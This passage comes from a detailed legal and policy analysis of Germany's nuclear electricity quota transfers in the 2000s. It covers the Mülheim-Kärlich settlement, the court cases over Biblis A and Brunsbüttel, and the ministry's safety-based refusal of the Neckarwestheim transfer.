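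The law was weak because it compared the two plants only with each other. It could have required consent for every transfer to a reactor licensed before a certain year, regardless of the donor's age. The Commission's own dividing line would have worked as the cutoff, and the Stade sale would then have gone to the Environment Ministry for consent.

### The record at the end of 2010

Operators completed three transfers in the first eleven years of the count. The dates and amounts in the table come from the Office's records, and the effects are calculated from each plant's output.

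| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount (TWh) | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2002 or early 2003 | Philippsburg 1 | Obrigheim | 5.50 | New to old | About 25 more months for Obrigheim, about 10 fewer for Philippsburg 1 |
| 11 May 2010 | Stade | Biblis A | 4.79 | Old to new | Up to 6 more months at full power |
| 30 June 2010 | Mülheim-Kärlich | Biblis B | 8.10 | Special rule | Up to 10 more months at the output of 2010 |

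Together, these three transfers moved 18.4 TWh, or 0.7% of all the quota the law had distributed. Only the Stade transfer was a sale between competitors; EnBW and RWE made the other two within their own fleets. The ministry refused further applications to move quota to old reactors, which would have raised the total. Companies could move quota from an old plant to a new one without permission, but none did so until 2010.

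One likely reason is that a company that stopped an old reactor in 2000 to lengthen Emsland's life would have given up income immediately in return for income after 2020. At an interest rate of 8%, a euro due in twenty years is worth about 21 cents today, so the transfer would have been profitable only if the old plant earned less than about a fifth as much per kilowatt-hour as Emsland would later. A company would probably have wanted to close a plant that earned so little anyway.

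Extra quota was worth far more to an old reactor that had nearly used up its own than to a younger one. The owner could use it immediately and keep the reactor open in case parliament changed the law. Once a reactor's quota was gone, its owner could not count on a later law to restore the right to generate. For much of the decade, companies therefore had better reasons to want quota for their oldest plants, although the transfer rules were meant to move it to the youngest.

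Biblis B was further from running out of quota than neighbouring Biblis A when it received 8.1 TWh in June 2010. Without the transfer, it would have ended the year with 1.36 TWh, enough for about seven weeks of operation. The transferred quota came from Mülheim-Kärlich, and RWE could use it only at reactors named in the law, which included Biblis B but not Biblis A.

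## The quota of Mülheim-Kärlich and the claims of Biblis A and Brunsbüttel

Mülheim-Kärlich had generated nothing since 1988, yet the 2002 law gave it a quota of 107.25 TWh, almost as much as Biblis A and Brunsbüttel combined. RWE obtained this quota by giving up a lawsuit and a licence application. RWE later tried to use 30 TWh of it at Biblis A, and Brunsbüttel's operating company asked for another 15 TWh. Both requests depended on how to read a footnote, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected them in March 2009.

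### Quota in place of damages

RWE applied for a licence to build Mülheim-Kärlich in December 1972. In 1975 the authorities in Rhineland-Palatinate granted the first of several partial licences, on which the later ones depended, and the company finished the reactor in 1986. According to Wieland, the reactor had completed almost two years of testing and 100 days of regular operation when the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first licence in September 1988. The state issued a replacement in 1990. In November 1995 the higher administrative court in Koblenz found the replacement unlawful too, because the authorities had not properly examined how the plant was designed to withstand earthquakes. The Federal Administrative Court upheld that ruling in 1998.

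RWE meanwhile sued Rhineland-Palatinate for damages over the faulty 1975 licence. In 1997 it won a partial victory at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which sent the case back to Koblenz. When the negotiators met in 2000, RWE had a finished reactor that it could not legally run, an application that might fail again, and a damages claim with some prospect of success.

In the agreement of June 2000, RWE gave up the application and the lawsuit in return for the quota. The parties declared that this settled every claim arising from the licensing procedure and the reactor's idle years. RWE withdrew what remained of the application on 21 June 2001, ten days after the parties signed the agreement. The state's environment ministry licensed the reactor's decommissioning three years later (Ministerium für Umwelt und Forsten Rheinland-Pfalz, *Genehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 3 des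 Atomgesetzes*, 2004).

Mülheim-Kärlich's quota of 107.25 TWh could not have come from the formula used for the other quotas, because the plant had no output in the 1990s to serve as a reference volume. Annex 3 gives no date for the start of its commercial operation. The parties presumably bargained over the amount. If Stay was right that the quota represented eleven years of operation, they assumed 9.75 TWh a year, about what Grafenrheinfeld produced in a good year.

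For the nineteen running reactors, the quotas limited a right to generate that the operators already had. RWE had no valid licence for Mülheim-Kärlich, so the quota for that reactor was much closer to a payment. Wieland points out that nobody knew in 2000 whether the reactor would ever run again and so add to the risks of nuclear power. The government wanted RWE to stop litigating, so it accepted that the quota might allow extra nuclear electricity.

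The 107.25 TWh could have been worth about €4.1 billion to RWE. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Rechtliche Bewertung des RWE-Antrags zur Laufzeitverlängerung für Biblis A*, an environmental group's legal assessment, cites a 2006 estimate that one more year of operation would earn the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor €300 million in additional profit. The €4.1 billion figure applies that estimate to the whole 107.25 TWh, assuming the reactor runs at 90% of its maximum output and so earns about 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The group opposed nuclear power and had reason to choose a high estimate. The calculation also ignores how long RWE might have to wait before using the quota.

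RWE had sued Rhineland-Palatinate, which was not a party to the agreement. The federal government used the agreement to end the claim against the state, and neither government had to pay RWE. But the quota allowed other reactors to run longer, which would produce more spent fuel.

### The seven permitted recipients

Under the agreement, the quota would go to Emsland "or other newer plants", Gundremmingen B and C, and Biblis B, which could take at most 20%. The law named the newer plants, listed all the recipients in a footnote to Annex 3, and stated the limit for Biblis B as 21.45 TWh.

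The table gives the closing dates expected at the beginning of 2009 for the seven reactors, as listed in *German court forbids longer running times older nukes*, an article from the anti-nuclear organisation WISE. The dates assume that no reactor receives additional quota.

| Permitted recipient | Start of commercial operation | Expected closure | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis B | 31 January 1977 | 2010 | 21.45 TWh |
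| Gundremmingen B | 19 July 1984 | 2015 | None |
| Gundremmingen C | 18 January 1985 | 2015 | None |
| Brokdorf | 22 December 1986 | 2019 | None |
| Isar 2 | 9 April 1988 | 2020 | None |
| Emsland | 20 June 1988 | 2020 | None |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 15 April 1989 | 2022 | None |

Brokdorf, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 were the four youngest reactors in the country. The parties considered younger plants less dangerous, and Wieland thinks this is why they listed these four. He attributes the inclusion of the other three to RWE's commercial interests, since they belonged to its group. Age alone cannot explain the selection, because the drafters left out Philippsburg 2 and Grohnde, which were both slightly newer than the two Gundremmingen reactors on the list.

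Under the list, RWE could use little of the quota soon. Six of the seven reactors had enough quota of their own to run until at least 2015. Only Biblis B was likely to need more before then, and the 21.45 TWh it was allowed to receive would last about two and a half years at its reference volume. RWE would have to keep the remaining 85.8 TWh for a long time or find a buyer willing to pay for it years in advance. Biblis A, which RWE wholly owned, would run out much sooner but was not on the list.

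### A chain through Biblis B

The coalition treaty of 2005 left the phase-out unchanged, so the operators' best hope was a different majority after the next federal election, due in 2009. They needed their oldest reactors to last until then. On 16 June 2006 the Financial Times Deutschland, citing people in the industry, reported that the operators were discussing a "chain" or "ring" exchange of quota, meant to keep as many reactors as possible running into the next parliamentary term.

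In the newspaper's example, RWE would transfer part of Mülheim-Kärlich's quota to Biblis B and then pass it on to Vattenfall for Brunsbüttel. Lawyers call this a chain transfer because the quota goes through an intermediate reactor to one that cannot receive it directly. Brunsbüttel was not on the list of permitted recipients, but Biblis B was. Because Biblis B was nine days older than Brunsbüttel, the second transfer would need only a notification.

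Biblis B was the only permitted recipient that could pass quota on to Brunsbüttel without the Environment Ministry's consent. The other six were younger than Brunsbüttel, and transfers from a younger plant to an older one required consent. The route did not work for Biblis A because it was almost two years older than Biblis B.

The Atomic Energy Act did not expressly address chain transfers. Böwing, a legal commentator whom Wieland cites, concluded that they were lawful and that the authorities should compare the recipient only with the reactor passing on the quota, regardless of where the quota originated. Wieland thought this would defeat the transfer rules. The Act refers to transferring quotas "according to Annex 3", and the annex gives each reactor exactly one. The conditions for a transfer depend on the donor's age and whether it has closed, and a series of transfers would obscure both.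 For Mülheim-Kärlich, Wieland also relied on the rule that operators may produce its quota only in the listed reactors.

A ban on transferring quota a second time raises an accounting problem. A reactor that has received quota still has some of its own, which its owner may transfer, and nobody can tell one terawatt-hour from another. Wieland rejected the comparison with grain, heating oil or wine mixed in a tank, because a quota is only a permission to produce. He proposed that a reactor use up its original quota first. Its owner could then transfer only what remained of that original quota.

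This rule would have left the companies an easy alternative. At its reference volume of 8.50 TWh a year, Biblis B would have used about 55 TWh by June 2006 and had about 26 TWh of its own allocation left. RWE could have transferred 15 TWh of that to Brunsbüttel by notification and replaced it with 15 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich. Brunsbüttel would have gained as much as from a chain transfer, without receiving any of the restricted quota. Wieland's rule would have prevented this only after Biblis B had used most of its own allocation.

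The operators completed neither version. RWE did not pass on the quota that Biblis B received from Mülheim-Kärlich in 2010.

### The two applications

In a letter dated 25 September 2006, RWE applied to the Environment Ministry to move 30 TWh directly from Mülheim-Kärlich to Biblis A or, if the ministry refused, to move the same amount from Emsland. At its reference volume, Biblis A would have needed about three years and eight months to produce 30 TWh.

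On 6 March 2007 Brunsbüttel's operating company applied for 15 TWh of the same quota. This would have lasted about three years at Brunsbüttel's reference volume, or a little over two at full power. The two requests together came to 45 TWh, or 42% of Mülheim-Kärlich's quota.

RWE said it wanted Biblis A and Biblis B to close at about the same time. In a later statement quoted by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the company called the transfer "totally justifiable" in terms of technical safety and argued that Germany would struggle to meet its climate targets without nuclear power. Gerd Jaeger, a member of RWE Power's executive board, said the company wanted to keep its nuclear option open.

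To keep the option open, the utilities mainly needed to keep the reactors running until the election at the end of September 2009. *Power Struggle* (2008), a report by the German broadcaster DW, says they hoped a new majority would reverse the phase-out. But both companies asked for far more quota than they needed to reach the election. The French energy site Enerzine gave 2008 as the planned closing date for Biblis A. Even if the reactor had run out of quota at the start of that year, it would have needed only about 14 TWh to continue until the election. Brunsbüttel was due to close in the spring of 2009 before a later outage changed the date, so about 2.5 TWh would have been enough. The companies probably wanted the rest because old reactors that had already paid for themselves were profitable, and because they could not be sure the election would produce the majority they hoped for.

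### Could the ministry add a reactor to the list?

Paragraph 1d of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act governs the quota of Mülheim-Kärlich. It applies the three usual sentences on transfers, including the one on ministerial consent. It also allows operators to produce the quota only after transferring it to the reactors "listed there" in Annex 3, and only in those reactors. The main table of the annex lists every reactor in the country, while the footnote lists seven. The dispute was about whether "there" refers to the table or the footnote.

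Fritz Ossenbühl gave the companies' answer in a legal opinion for RWE and Vattenfall in March 2006, and Leidinger made a similar argument in a law journal later that year. According to Wieland, both took "there" to mean the whole table. On that reading, the condition only prevented RWE from producing the quota at Mülheim-Kärlich itself. Everything else fell under the general rules, under which the ministry could consent to a transfer from a newer reactor to an older one.

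Ossenbühl and Leidinger found support in the wording of the agreement. The parties had allowed RWE to transfer the 107.25 TWh under the general transfer clause, which required the monitoring group's agreement before quota could move from a newer reactor to an older one. Directly afterwards, the parties stated their agreement on the named reactors. The German text uses the word *Einvernehmen* in both places. Ossenbühl and Leidinger concluded that the parties had consented in advance to transfers to the reactors listed in the footnote, and that RWE would have to ask for consent in any other case.

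The drafters wrote in the reasons for the bill that paragraph 1d implemented the agreement "including the restrictions" on transfers, which was a difficulty for this reading. Ossenbühl and Leidinger replied that their reading still left a real restriction. Mülheim-Kärlich had closed, so the ordinary exception for closures would have let RWE move all 107.25 TWh to any reactor without consent. Under the special rule, RWE needed consent for transfers to any reactor not listed in the footnote. Leidinger also argued that a complete ban on economically sensible transfers would violate the owners' fundamental rights.

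Wieland defended the ministry's position that the list was exhaustive. He read "there" as referring to Mülheim-Kärlich's own entry in the annex, where the drafters had attached the footnote. He also noted that paragraph 1d adds no new consent requirement, and concluded that the "restrictions" mentioned in the reasons must concern which reactors could receive the quota. In its 2000 glossary, the ministry had likewise said that RWE could transfer the quota to "certain other" plants.

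His most important argument was that the list formed part of a settlement. RWE had given up its application and its lawsuit in return for a set amount of quota that it could use at the listed reactors. The government had accepted a possible increase in nuclear risk, but limited it by choosing newer plants and a few that mattered to RWE. Letting RWE add Biblis A later would give it more than the parties had agreed and unbalance the settlement.

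This reasoning also restricted Wieland's client. If the list was part of a bargain, the ministry could not use its discretion to block a transfer to a reactor on it, even an old one such as Biblis B. Another lawyer, Posser, thought that RWE needed no consent because Mülheim-Kärlich had closed permanently. Rebentisch objected that the reactor had never held the final licence for unrestricted operation, so RWE could not have ended such operation. He also thought that no one could apply to decommission a plant whose basic licence a court had annulled, but the decommissioning licence of July 2004 shows that this was possible.

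Wieland answered the constitutional objection briefly, arguing that a transfer was a benefit offered by the law and that refusing a benefit did not interfere with anyone's fundamental rights. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's 2016 ruling that quotas were not property in their own right gave this view some support, but the court also objected to a later cut in the Mülheim-Kärlich quota without compensation, as RWE reported in *German Federal Constitutional Court rules parts of 13th amendment to Nuclear Energy* (2016).

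The companies' interpretation had some merit because it explained why paragraph 1d mentions ministerial consent. That mention is hard to explain if the list was closed and the listed reactors needed no consent, so Wieland had to read it as concerning only the procedure and effects of a transfer. He also overstated his case when he called the list pointless on any other reading, because Ossenbühl had given it a purpose. Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that the ministry had no power of consent because Mülheim-Kärlich fell under paragraph 1d and not under the general rules, but paragraph 1d refers to those rules.

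Even so, the ministry had the better argument. The parties had limited Biblis B to 21.45 TWh, so it would have been strange to leave RWE free to request 30 TWh for the older Biblis A. The companies could answer that the need for consent was protection enough, but then Biblis B would not have needed a limit either. Most of the legal literature also considered the list exhaustive. Wieland names Huber, Rebentisch, Roßnagel and probably Posser as holding this view.

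Even if RWE and Vattenfall had won this argument, the ministry could still have refused its consent, and the minister, Sigmar Gabriel of the SPD, wanted the old reactors closed. Relying on the exhaustive list was easier for the ministry than refusing on the merits, because it did not have to compare the safety of any two reactors or defend a discretionary decision in court.

### From the ministry to the Federal Administrative Court

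Gabriel announced a preliminary refusal of RWE's request in early March 2007. According to Enerzine, the ministry made the refusal final after examining the arguments of the company's lawyers. NS Energy's *RWE's application to extend life of nuclear plant blocked*, citing the news service Platts, reports that Gabriel refused because nuclear law did not allow a transfer from Mülheim-Kärlich to Biblis A and because the request contradicted the agreement the utilities had signed.

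The companies went to court in the states where the two reactors stood. In January 2008 the higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein ruled against the transfer to Brunsbüttel. The higher administrative court of Hesse, in Kassel, rejected RWE's claim for Biblis A in late February. DW reported that both courts had agreed with the ministry's position and that RWE would appeal to the Federal Administrative Court.

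The federal court in Leipzig decided both cases on 26 March 2009 and upheld the lower courts' rulings. It held that RWE could transfer the remaining quota of Mülheim-Kärlich only to the seven reactors on the list, so neither Biblis A nor Brunsbüttel could receive any of it. Because the list was exhaustive, ministerial consent could not have permitted the transfers, and the safety of the two reactors was irrelevant.

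Nuclear Engineering International called the judgment an important victory for Gabriel and described the seven permitted recipients as "younger" plants. Six of them were younger than Brunsbüttel, but Biblis B was nine days older, which is why the chain transfer would have been possible. The judgment therefore enforced the terms of RWE's settlement more than any consistent rule about age. Brunsbüttel's owners could fairly have complained that their reactor was younger than one on the list, but the list reflected what RWE, which did not own Brunsbüttel, had bargained for in 2000.

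The companies lost the case, but their reactors were broken for so long that they still had quota left at the election. In early 2008 DW expected Biblis A to run out of quota around September 2009. A year later the expected date was 2010, and the Environment Ministry calculated that the reactor had about 180 days of operation left. That is about 5 TWh at full power, which RWE could spread over a much longer period while it carried out repairs.

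Brunsbüttel had been offline since an incident on 28 June 2007. In November 2008 MSGF Schleswig-Holstein, the state ministry responsible for reactor safety, reported that the plant still needed a series of safety checks and some considerable repairs before it could restart (*Sachstandsbericht über den Stand der Arbeiten in den Kernkraftwerken Krümmel und Brunsbüttel*, 2008). The operator also needed the ministry's approval to restart the reactor. By January 2009 the expected closing date had moved from spring 2009 to 2012, and Vattenfall said after the judgment that the plant had another two years of operation left.

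A fixed closing date would have shut both reactors before the vote. Under the quota system, their owners could wait, without a transfer or anyone's consent, for a new government that they hoped would let every reactor run for at least 40 years. Meanwhile, RWE continued its case for quota from Emsland, and Vattenfall had applied for quota from Krümmel. The footnote did not bar these requests, because Emsland and Krümmel had ordinary quotas.

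## Neckarwestheim 1 and the dispute over moving quota to older reactors

The footnote that stopped RWE and Vattenfall in court covered only Mülheim-Kärlich's quota. Companies could still ask to move quota from a newer operating reactor to an older one, and RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall each did so between September 2006 and May 2007. The Environment Ministry compared the safety of the reactors and refused all three requests. The Atomic Energy Act required the ministry's consent but did not say on what grounds the ministry could refuse, and lawyers on the companies' side argued that it had no right to compare safety at all.

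### Eight years gained and five years lost

EnBW made the largest request on 21 December 2006, when it applied to move 46.9 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2, the youngest reactor in the country, to Neckarwestheim 1, which stood on the same site and was twelve years older. This was 82% of unit 1's original quota and 20% of unit 2's. According to World Nuclear News' *EnBW applies for transfer of generating quotas at Neckarwestheim*, unit 1 would have run about eight years longer and unit 2 about five years less, so both would have closed in 2017.

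As with the transfer to Obrigheim, the older reactor was smaller and needed longer to produce the same electricity. At their reference volumes of 6.10 and 10.51 TWh a year, 46.9 TWh would have lasted 7.7 years at unit 1 and 4.5 years at unit 2, which roughly matches the periods in the application. The transfer would therefore have added about 3.2 years to the two reactors' combined operating time.

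Those extra years matter if the chance of a serious accident depends on how long a reactor runs. EnBW's plan would have exchanged 4.5 years of risk at unit 2 for 7.7 years at unit 1. The overall chance of an accident would have stayed the same only if unit 1 were about 42% less likely than unit 2 to have one in any given year. But a smaller reactor contains less radioactive material. If the damage from an accident rose in proportion to a reactor's output, the two effects would cancel out, and unit 1 would only have had to match unit 2's yearly chance of an accident.

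EnBW (2008) justified the transfer by arguing that running the two units side by side for as long as possible would bring savings, since they could share staff, coordinate maintenance and buy spare parts together. World Nuclear News' *EnBW could fight for its oldest reactor* adds that the company expected to secure 400 jobs, and that unit 1 also generated electricity at the special frequency used by the German railways. It also reports that EnBW, like the other operators, wanted its old reactor to be running after the 2009 election.

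### The refusal of 12 June 2008

In March 2007, three months after applying, EnBW sued the ministry in the higher administrative court in Mannheim for failing to decide. The court suspended the case until the ministry decided, which took another fifteen months.

On 12 June 2008 Environment Minister Sigmar Gabriel rejected the application. According to the German radiation newsletter Strahlentelex (2008), the ministry found that unit 1 had smaller safety reserves than unit 2, and that Germany did not need it to run longer for energy supply or the climate. Unit 1 belonged to the second of Germany's four generations of pressurised water reactors, and its construction began in 1972. Unit 2 belonged to the fourth, and its construction began ten years later, after the government had issued new safety criteria in 1977.

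*Sicherheitstechnische Bewertung des Kernkraftwerks Neckarwestheim I (GKN I)* (Renneberg, 2011) lists the main differences the ministry had found. Unit 1's safety systems were too close together and too dependent on one another, so a fire was more likely to destroy several at once. The unit had less reserve coolant and pumping capacity to prevent a meltdown, and its emergency diesel generators were fewer and less reliable than current standards required. Higher stresses in the main coolant pipe could make cracks form sooner and grow faster. An earthquake close to the plant's design limit would probably disable the control room, forcing staff to work from an emergency post and operate many systems by hand.

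The operating records also differed. GRS, a technical organisation that assesses reactor safety for the government, found that safety equipment had to respond, or started by mistake, about ten times as often at unit 1 as at unit 2. Unit 1's emergency diesels had to start five times as often. In 2006 the staff of unit 1 together received about five times as much radiation as the staff of unit 2.

Unit 1 had been in commercial operation for 31 years by then and unit 2 for 19. If the diesel count covered both reactors' whole lives, unit 1's longer record would explain a ratio of about 1.6, but not five. The records are useful evidence because they reflect refits as well as the original design. If refits had made up for unit 1's old design, it should have had fewer faults than it did.

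In its first response, EnBW called the application "legally acceptable, well founded and correct" and reserved the right to take further legal action. World Nuclear News noted that the earlier closure of unit 2 did not appear to have swayed the ministry.

### Emsland and Krümmel

RWE's fallback request was to move 30 TWh of quota from Emsland to Biblis A. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rejects capacity switch*, the company hoped to keep Biblis A running until 2011. Gabriel left the Emsland request open when he announced his refusal of the Mülheim-Kärlich transfer in March 2007, but he had rejected it by June 2008. Deutsche Umwelthilfe had objected that RWE wanted to move quota from Germany's second-youngest reactor to its oldest, contrary to parliament's intent.

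Vattenfall applied in May 2007 to move 15 TWh from Krümmel to Brunsbüttel, two months after Brunsbüttel's operating company had requested the same amount from Mülheim-Kärlich. According to the Electricity Forum's *Germany blocks Vattenfall Brunsbuettel reactor plan*, the transfer would have extended Brunsbüttel's life by two and a half years. Gabriel refused in 2009, before the election, on the grounds that Brunsbüttel had "even lower safety reserves" than Krümmel.

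The table compares the three requests. The years are calculated from each reactor's reference volume.

| Donor and recipient | Date of request | Amount (TWh) | Years gained by the older reactor | Years lost by the newer reactor | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emsland to Biblis A | 25 September 2006 | 30.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | By June 2008 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 to Neckarwestheim 1 | 21 December 2006 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 12 June 2008 |
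| Krümmel to Brunsbüttel | May 2007 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2009 |

Biblis A was a large reactor, so RWE's request would have added less than a year to the two plants' combined operating time.

Like the statute, the ministry's method compared the two plants only with each other. This was a weakness, because an old reactor passes more easily when the donor is poor. Krümmel and Brunsbüttel had both been shut since the summer of 2007 and needed refits before they could restart. Gabriel's wording suggests that he did not think highly of Krümmel either.

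### A permit or an exemption?

Since the Act named no criteria, lawyers argued about which of the two main types of consent in German administrative law it required. The first is a permit for an activity that the law allows in general but that an authority must check first. Anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the permit. The second is an exemption, which an authority can grant in unusual cases for an activity that the law prohibits in general. Applicants for an exemption can demand only that the authority use its discretion properly.

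Wieland considered the ministry's consent an exemption, but by his account Huber, Posser, Ossenbühl, and Sellner and Hennenhöfer all treated it as a permit. He relied on the structure of the rule, which first allows transfers to newer reactors and then allows transfers to older ones as a departure from that. He also pointed out that the industry had accepted the draft. Its association, Deutsches Atomforum, declared in July 2001 that the bill matched the "content and spirit" of the agreement. According to the reasons given for the bill, commercial gains from transfers must not come at the expense of safety.

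Mann's monograph on this sentence of the Act, *Rechtsfragen der Elektrizitätsmengenübertragung nach § 7 Abs. 1b Satz 2 Atomgesetz* (2009), rejected the idea of a rule with exceptions. The companies' side could also cite the agreement of June 2000, in which the parties said they would use transfers to move quota to more profitable plants, and that quota would "therefore" generally go from older plants to newer ones. The parties based this direction on profitability and did not mention safety.

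Wieland has the stronger argument on the statute, because the drafters gave safety as the reason for treating transfers to older reactors differently from transfers to newer ones. But they confused old and new in the sentence he relies on, which weakens his case. The industry's endorsement of the bill is also weaker evidence than he suggests, since a company can welcome a law without agreeing with all the reasons given for it.

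### Whether the ministry could compare safety

Wieland's opponents raised three objections to comparing the reactors' safety. They argued that only the state governments could judge safety, because the states supervised the reactors. They also argued that any reactor the supervisors allowed to run was legally safe, since the law did not distinguish degrees of safety. Finally, they pointed out that the Act let a company move quota to an older reactor without consent if it permanently closed the newer one, which would make little sense if parliament had thought such transfers dangerous.

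Wieland replied to the first two that the state and the ministry were answering different questions. The state supervisor checked whether a reactor was safe enough to use the quota it had. Parliament had accepted the risk of running the reactor, but only for a limited period. The ministry had to decide whether the reactor should run beyond that period, and a valid licence could not settle this because the right to generate electricity expired with the quota.

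The exception for closures is harder to explain. If EnBW had shut unit 2 in June 2008, the reactor would have had about 147 TWh left, assuming it had produced its reference volume each year. EnBW could have moved all of this quota to unit 1, the older reactor, without any safety check. That would have been enough to run unit 1 for another 24 years at 6.10 TWh a year.

Wieland answered that closing a reactor always improves safety, and that no company would give up a modern, profitable plant just to avoid an inspection. He is probably right about the companies. But his first claim assumes that the safety gained by closing one reactor outweighs the risk of running a less safe one for decades longer, and the Act did not require anyone to check that. The exception suggests that parliament paid less attention to safety than Wieland claimed, though it does not prove that safety was irrelevant.

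### Age and continuous refitting

Ossenbühl and Leidinger also disputed the premise that newer reactors are safer. They argued that German operators had been refitting their plants since they opened, sometimes for more than the plants had cost to build, so nobody could infer a reactor's safety from its age. Sellner and Hennenhöfer took a similar view.

Wieland conceded that the inference could fail in particular cases. An older reactor might have had a thorough refit after an accident while a younger one had barely changed, or two reactors might have started up within months of each other. He thought parliament allowed exemptions for this reason. The date of commercial operation created a presumption that an operator could rebut.

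This is a sensible use of age, and it leaves room for the refitting argument when the facts support it, which they did not at Neckarwestheim. When Renneberg asked in January 2011 what EnBW had done to improve unit 1 since 2008, the company declined to say. The state's environment ministry told him that EnBW had so far forgone fundamental refits, which would have needed large investments and long procedures, because the reactor was due to close.

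The quota system had weakened the case for refitting, because an owner with two years of production left had little reason to pay for work that would take years to earn back. EnBW could have replied that a transfer of 46.9 TWh would have made the work worthwhile. Wieland thought the law allowed the ministry to make its consent conditional on a refit, so that the transfer would take effect only once the operator had finished the work. The operator could propose this condition itself to avoid a refusal.

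### Who had to prove what

An authority in Germany normally has to establish the facts of a case on its own initiative, while the applicant is expected to help. Wieland's presumption required more of the operator, which had to explain why the usual concern about older reactors did not apply to its own plant. The ministry had to give a detailed answer only after the operator had done so. If the operator offered no explanation, the presumption stood and the ministry could refuse without examining the reactor closely.

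If consent was a permit, the operator had much less to prove, because it would have been entitled to any transfer that met the legal conditions. On Ossenbühl's view, those conditions were purely commercial, so the ministry would have needed a reason to refuse other than a general doubt about old reactors.

The three companies acted on this second view. All of them rejected the safety comparison and supplied no documents, even when the ministry asked for them. The ministry used papers it already held as federal supervisor and others that the state authority in Baden-Württemberg sent on request. Strahlentelex reports this from the ministry's side, but EnBW's refusal to answer Renneberg in 2011 is consistent with that account.

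EnBW's refusal to cooperate was consistent, since submitting safety data would have weakened its claim that such data were irrelevant. But it was risky, because if the courts allowed a comparison, they would see only the ministry's evidence. EnBW would have done better to submit its documents while objecting to the comparison, unless it expected them to confirm the ministry's findings.

The ministry also had a wide choice of method, and could compare designs against fixed requirements or estimate how likely various failures were. Operators had needed several years for their regular safety reviews, and experts about another year to examine them. Wieland concluded that the ministry could consider that experience when choosing a method, and that no fixed deadline applied. For a reactor with only two years of quota left, a review that long would have amounted to a refusal. Mann raised another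 timing problem, that the ministry would judge safety at one moment while the effects of the transfer came much later. In EnBW's case, a comparison made in 2008 would have had to justify operation until 2017.

### How far economic interests counted

Wieland accepted the companies' commercial interests as relevant but ranked them below safety. If the older reactor was less safe, the ministry had to refuse the transfer, however profitable. The ministry also could not replace a company's judgement of what was profitable with its own. It could check only whether the stated purpose was plausible, and in particular whether the company was really trying to use its quota efficiently or was waiting for a new government to change the law.

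EnBW's request did best on this check. Its two units shared a site, and its plan gave both the same closing date, four years before unit 2 was otherwise expected to stop. RWE also said it wanted Biblis A and B to close together, but its fallback took quota from a reactor at a different site. Even so, EnBW apparently wanted both lower costs and a new government. Whatever its main reason for requesting it, a transfer of 46.9 TWh would have kept unit 1 running past at least one election.

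The ministry could weigh other public interests too, such as energy supply and the disposal of spent fuel. Wieland did not think the ministry could use these interests to reopen parliament's decision to end nuclear power.

The transfer to Obrigheim a few years earlier does not fit Wieland's account well. Obrigheim was a first-generation reactor and would probably have failed a strict safety comparison with Philippsburg 1. The small amount transferred may have made the case unusual enough for an exemption, but politics is the simpler explanation, since EnBW's chairman claimed to have an understanding with Chancellor Schröder.

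### One ministry against two

By 2007, two of the three government offices involved supported the companies and one opposed them. During the dispute over Biblis A, World Nuclear News' *RWE tries persuasion before lawsuit* reported that Thomas de Maizière of the Chancellery and Economics Minister Michael Glos had both approved an extension. RWE's lawyers argued that approval from two of the three was enough.

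The Act gives this little support, because it requires the Environment Ministry itself to consent. Ossenbühl and Leidinger had a better argument, that the ministry needed the other two departments' agreement to refuse as well as to approve. Wieland disagreed, noting that the Act mentions their agreement only where the Environment Ministry has consented. He thought it reasonable to have a second check on approval, the riskier decision. He also cited the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires governments to keep reactor safety separate from the promotion of nuclear power, so he thought the Economics Ministry should not help decide whether a reactor was safe.

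Even if Ossenbühl and Leidinger were right, a disagreement would have left RWE without a decision, and so without its quota. Their argument could help the company only if the dispute went to the Chancellor or the cabinet, which Sellner and Hennenhöfer thought the government's rules of procedure provided for. But World Nuclear News reported suggestions that Chancellor Angela Merkel had already decided to let Gabriel prevail, to avoid trouble in the coalition.

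In March 2009, the Federal Administrative Court decided the Mülheim-Kärlich cases solely on the list of permitted recipients, so it did not settle the criteria for consent.

### Making the quota last

Neckarwestheim 1 was still operating after the September 2009 election, even without the transfer. Had it generated its reference volume each year, it would have used up its 57.35 TWh quota that May. EnBW sometimes ran it at reduced power and kept it shut for longer periods of maintenance and repair. By October 2010 it had averaged about 5.3 TWh a year, 13% below its reference volume, and still had 0.345 TWh left.

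That was enough for 18 days at full power. The reactor restarted on 23 December 2010 after its annual maintenance. Renneberg calculated that its original quota would have run out around 11 January 2011, but by then parliament had given it a larger quota.

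## What happened to the quotas when the law changed in 2010 and 2011

When parliament enlarged the quotas in December 2010, Neckarwestheim 1 and Biblis A had little or nothing left of their original ones. If both reactors had produced as much electricity each year as they did in a good year of the 1990s, they would have closed before the federal election of September 2009.

### Did the operators slow their reactors down?

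As early as 2007, observers suspected that operators would make their quotas last longer by keeping reactors off. World Nuclear News' *RWE delays restart of Biblis A and B* (2007) reports that the two Biblis reactors had lost a combined nine months to repairs of defective anchors from an earlier earthquake-protection refit. RWE blamed regulatory technicalities for a further delay. Observers speculated that RWE might voluntarily keep both units off for two more years, until the election, and that the owners of Neckarwestheim 1 and Brunsbüttel might do the same.

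The anchors gave RWE a genuine reason for that outage, but the evidence against EnBW is stronger. In October 2009, shortly after the election, Greenpeace and the magazine Der Spiegel obtained internal EnBW papers about Neckarwestheim 1. According to *Outdated nuclear power station strangled output to keep running* (2009), a press report reposted on the activist site linksunten, the reactor would have closed in mid-July 2009 at normal output. EnBW had cut production over 18 months, and a graphic of the plan marked the September election. One paper noted that the conservative parties and the liberal FDP had made "appropriate statements" about longer operation. EnBW replied that it had optimised its operating plans economically, that the election played no role in them, and that its critics were reading too much into routine procedures.

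The production figures fit the leaked papers better than the denial. In spring 2009 WISE estimated that the reactor had enough quota left for about 320 days of operation. About 18 months later it still had 18 days left, so it had produced roughly half of what it could have. Maintenance explains part of the shortfall. But in early 2010 EnBW said it was reducing output to make the quota last from spring into autumn. By then the new government had promised longer reactor lifetimes, and the company had less reason to be discreet.

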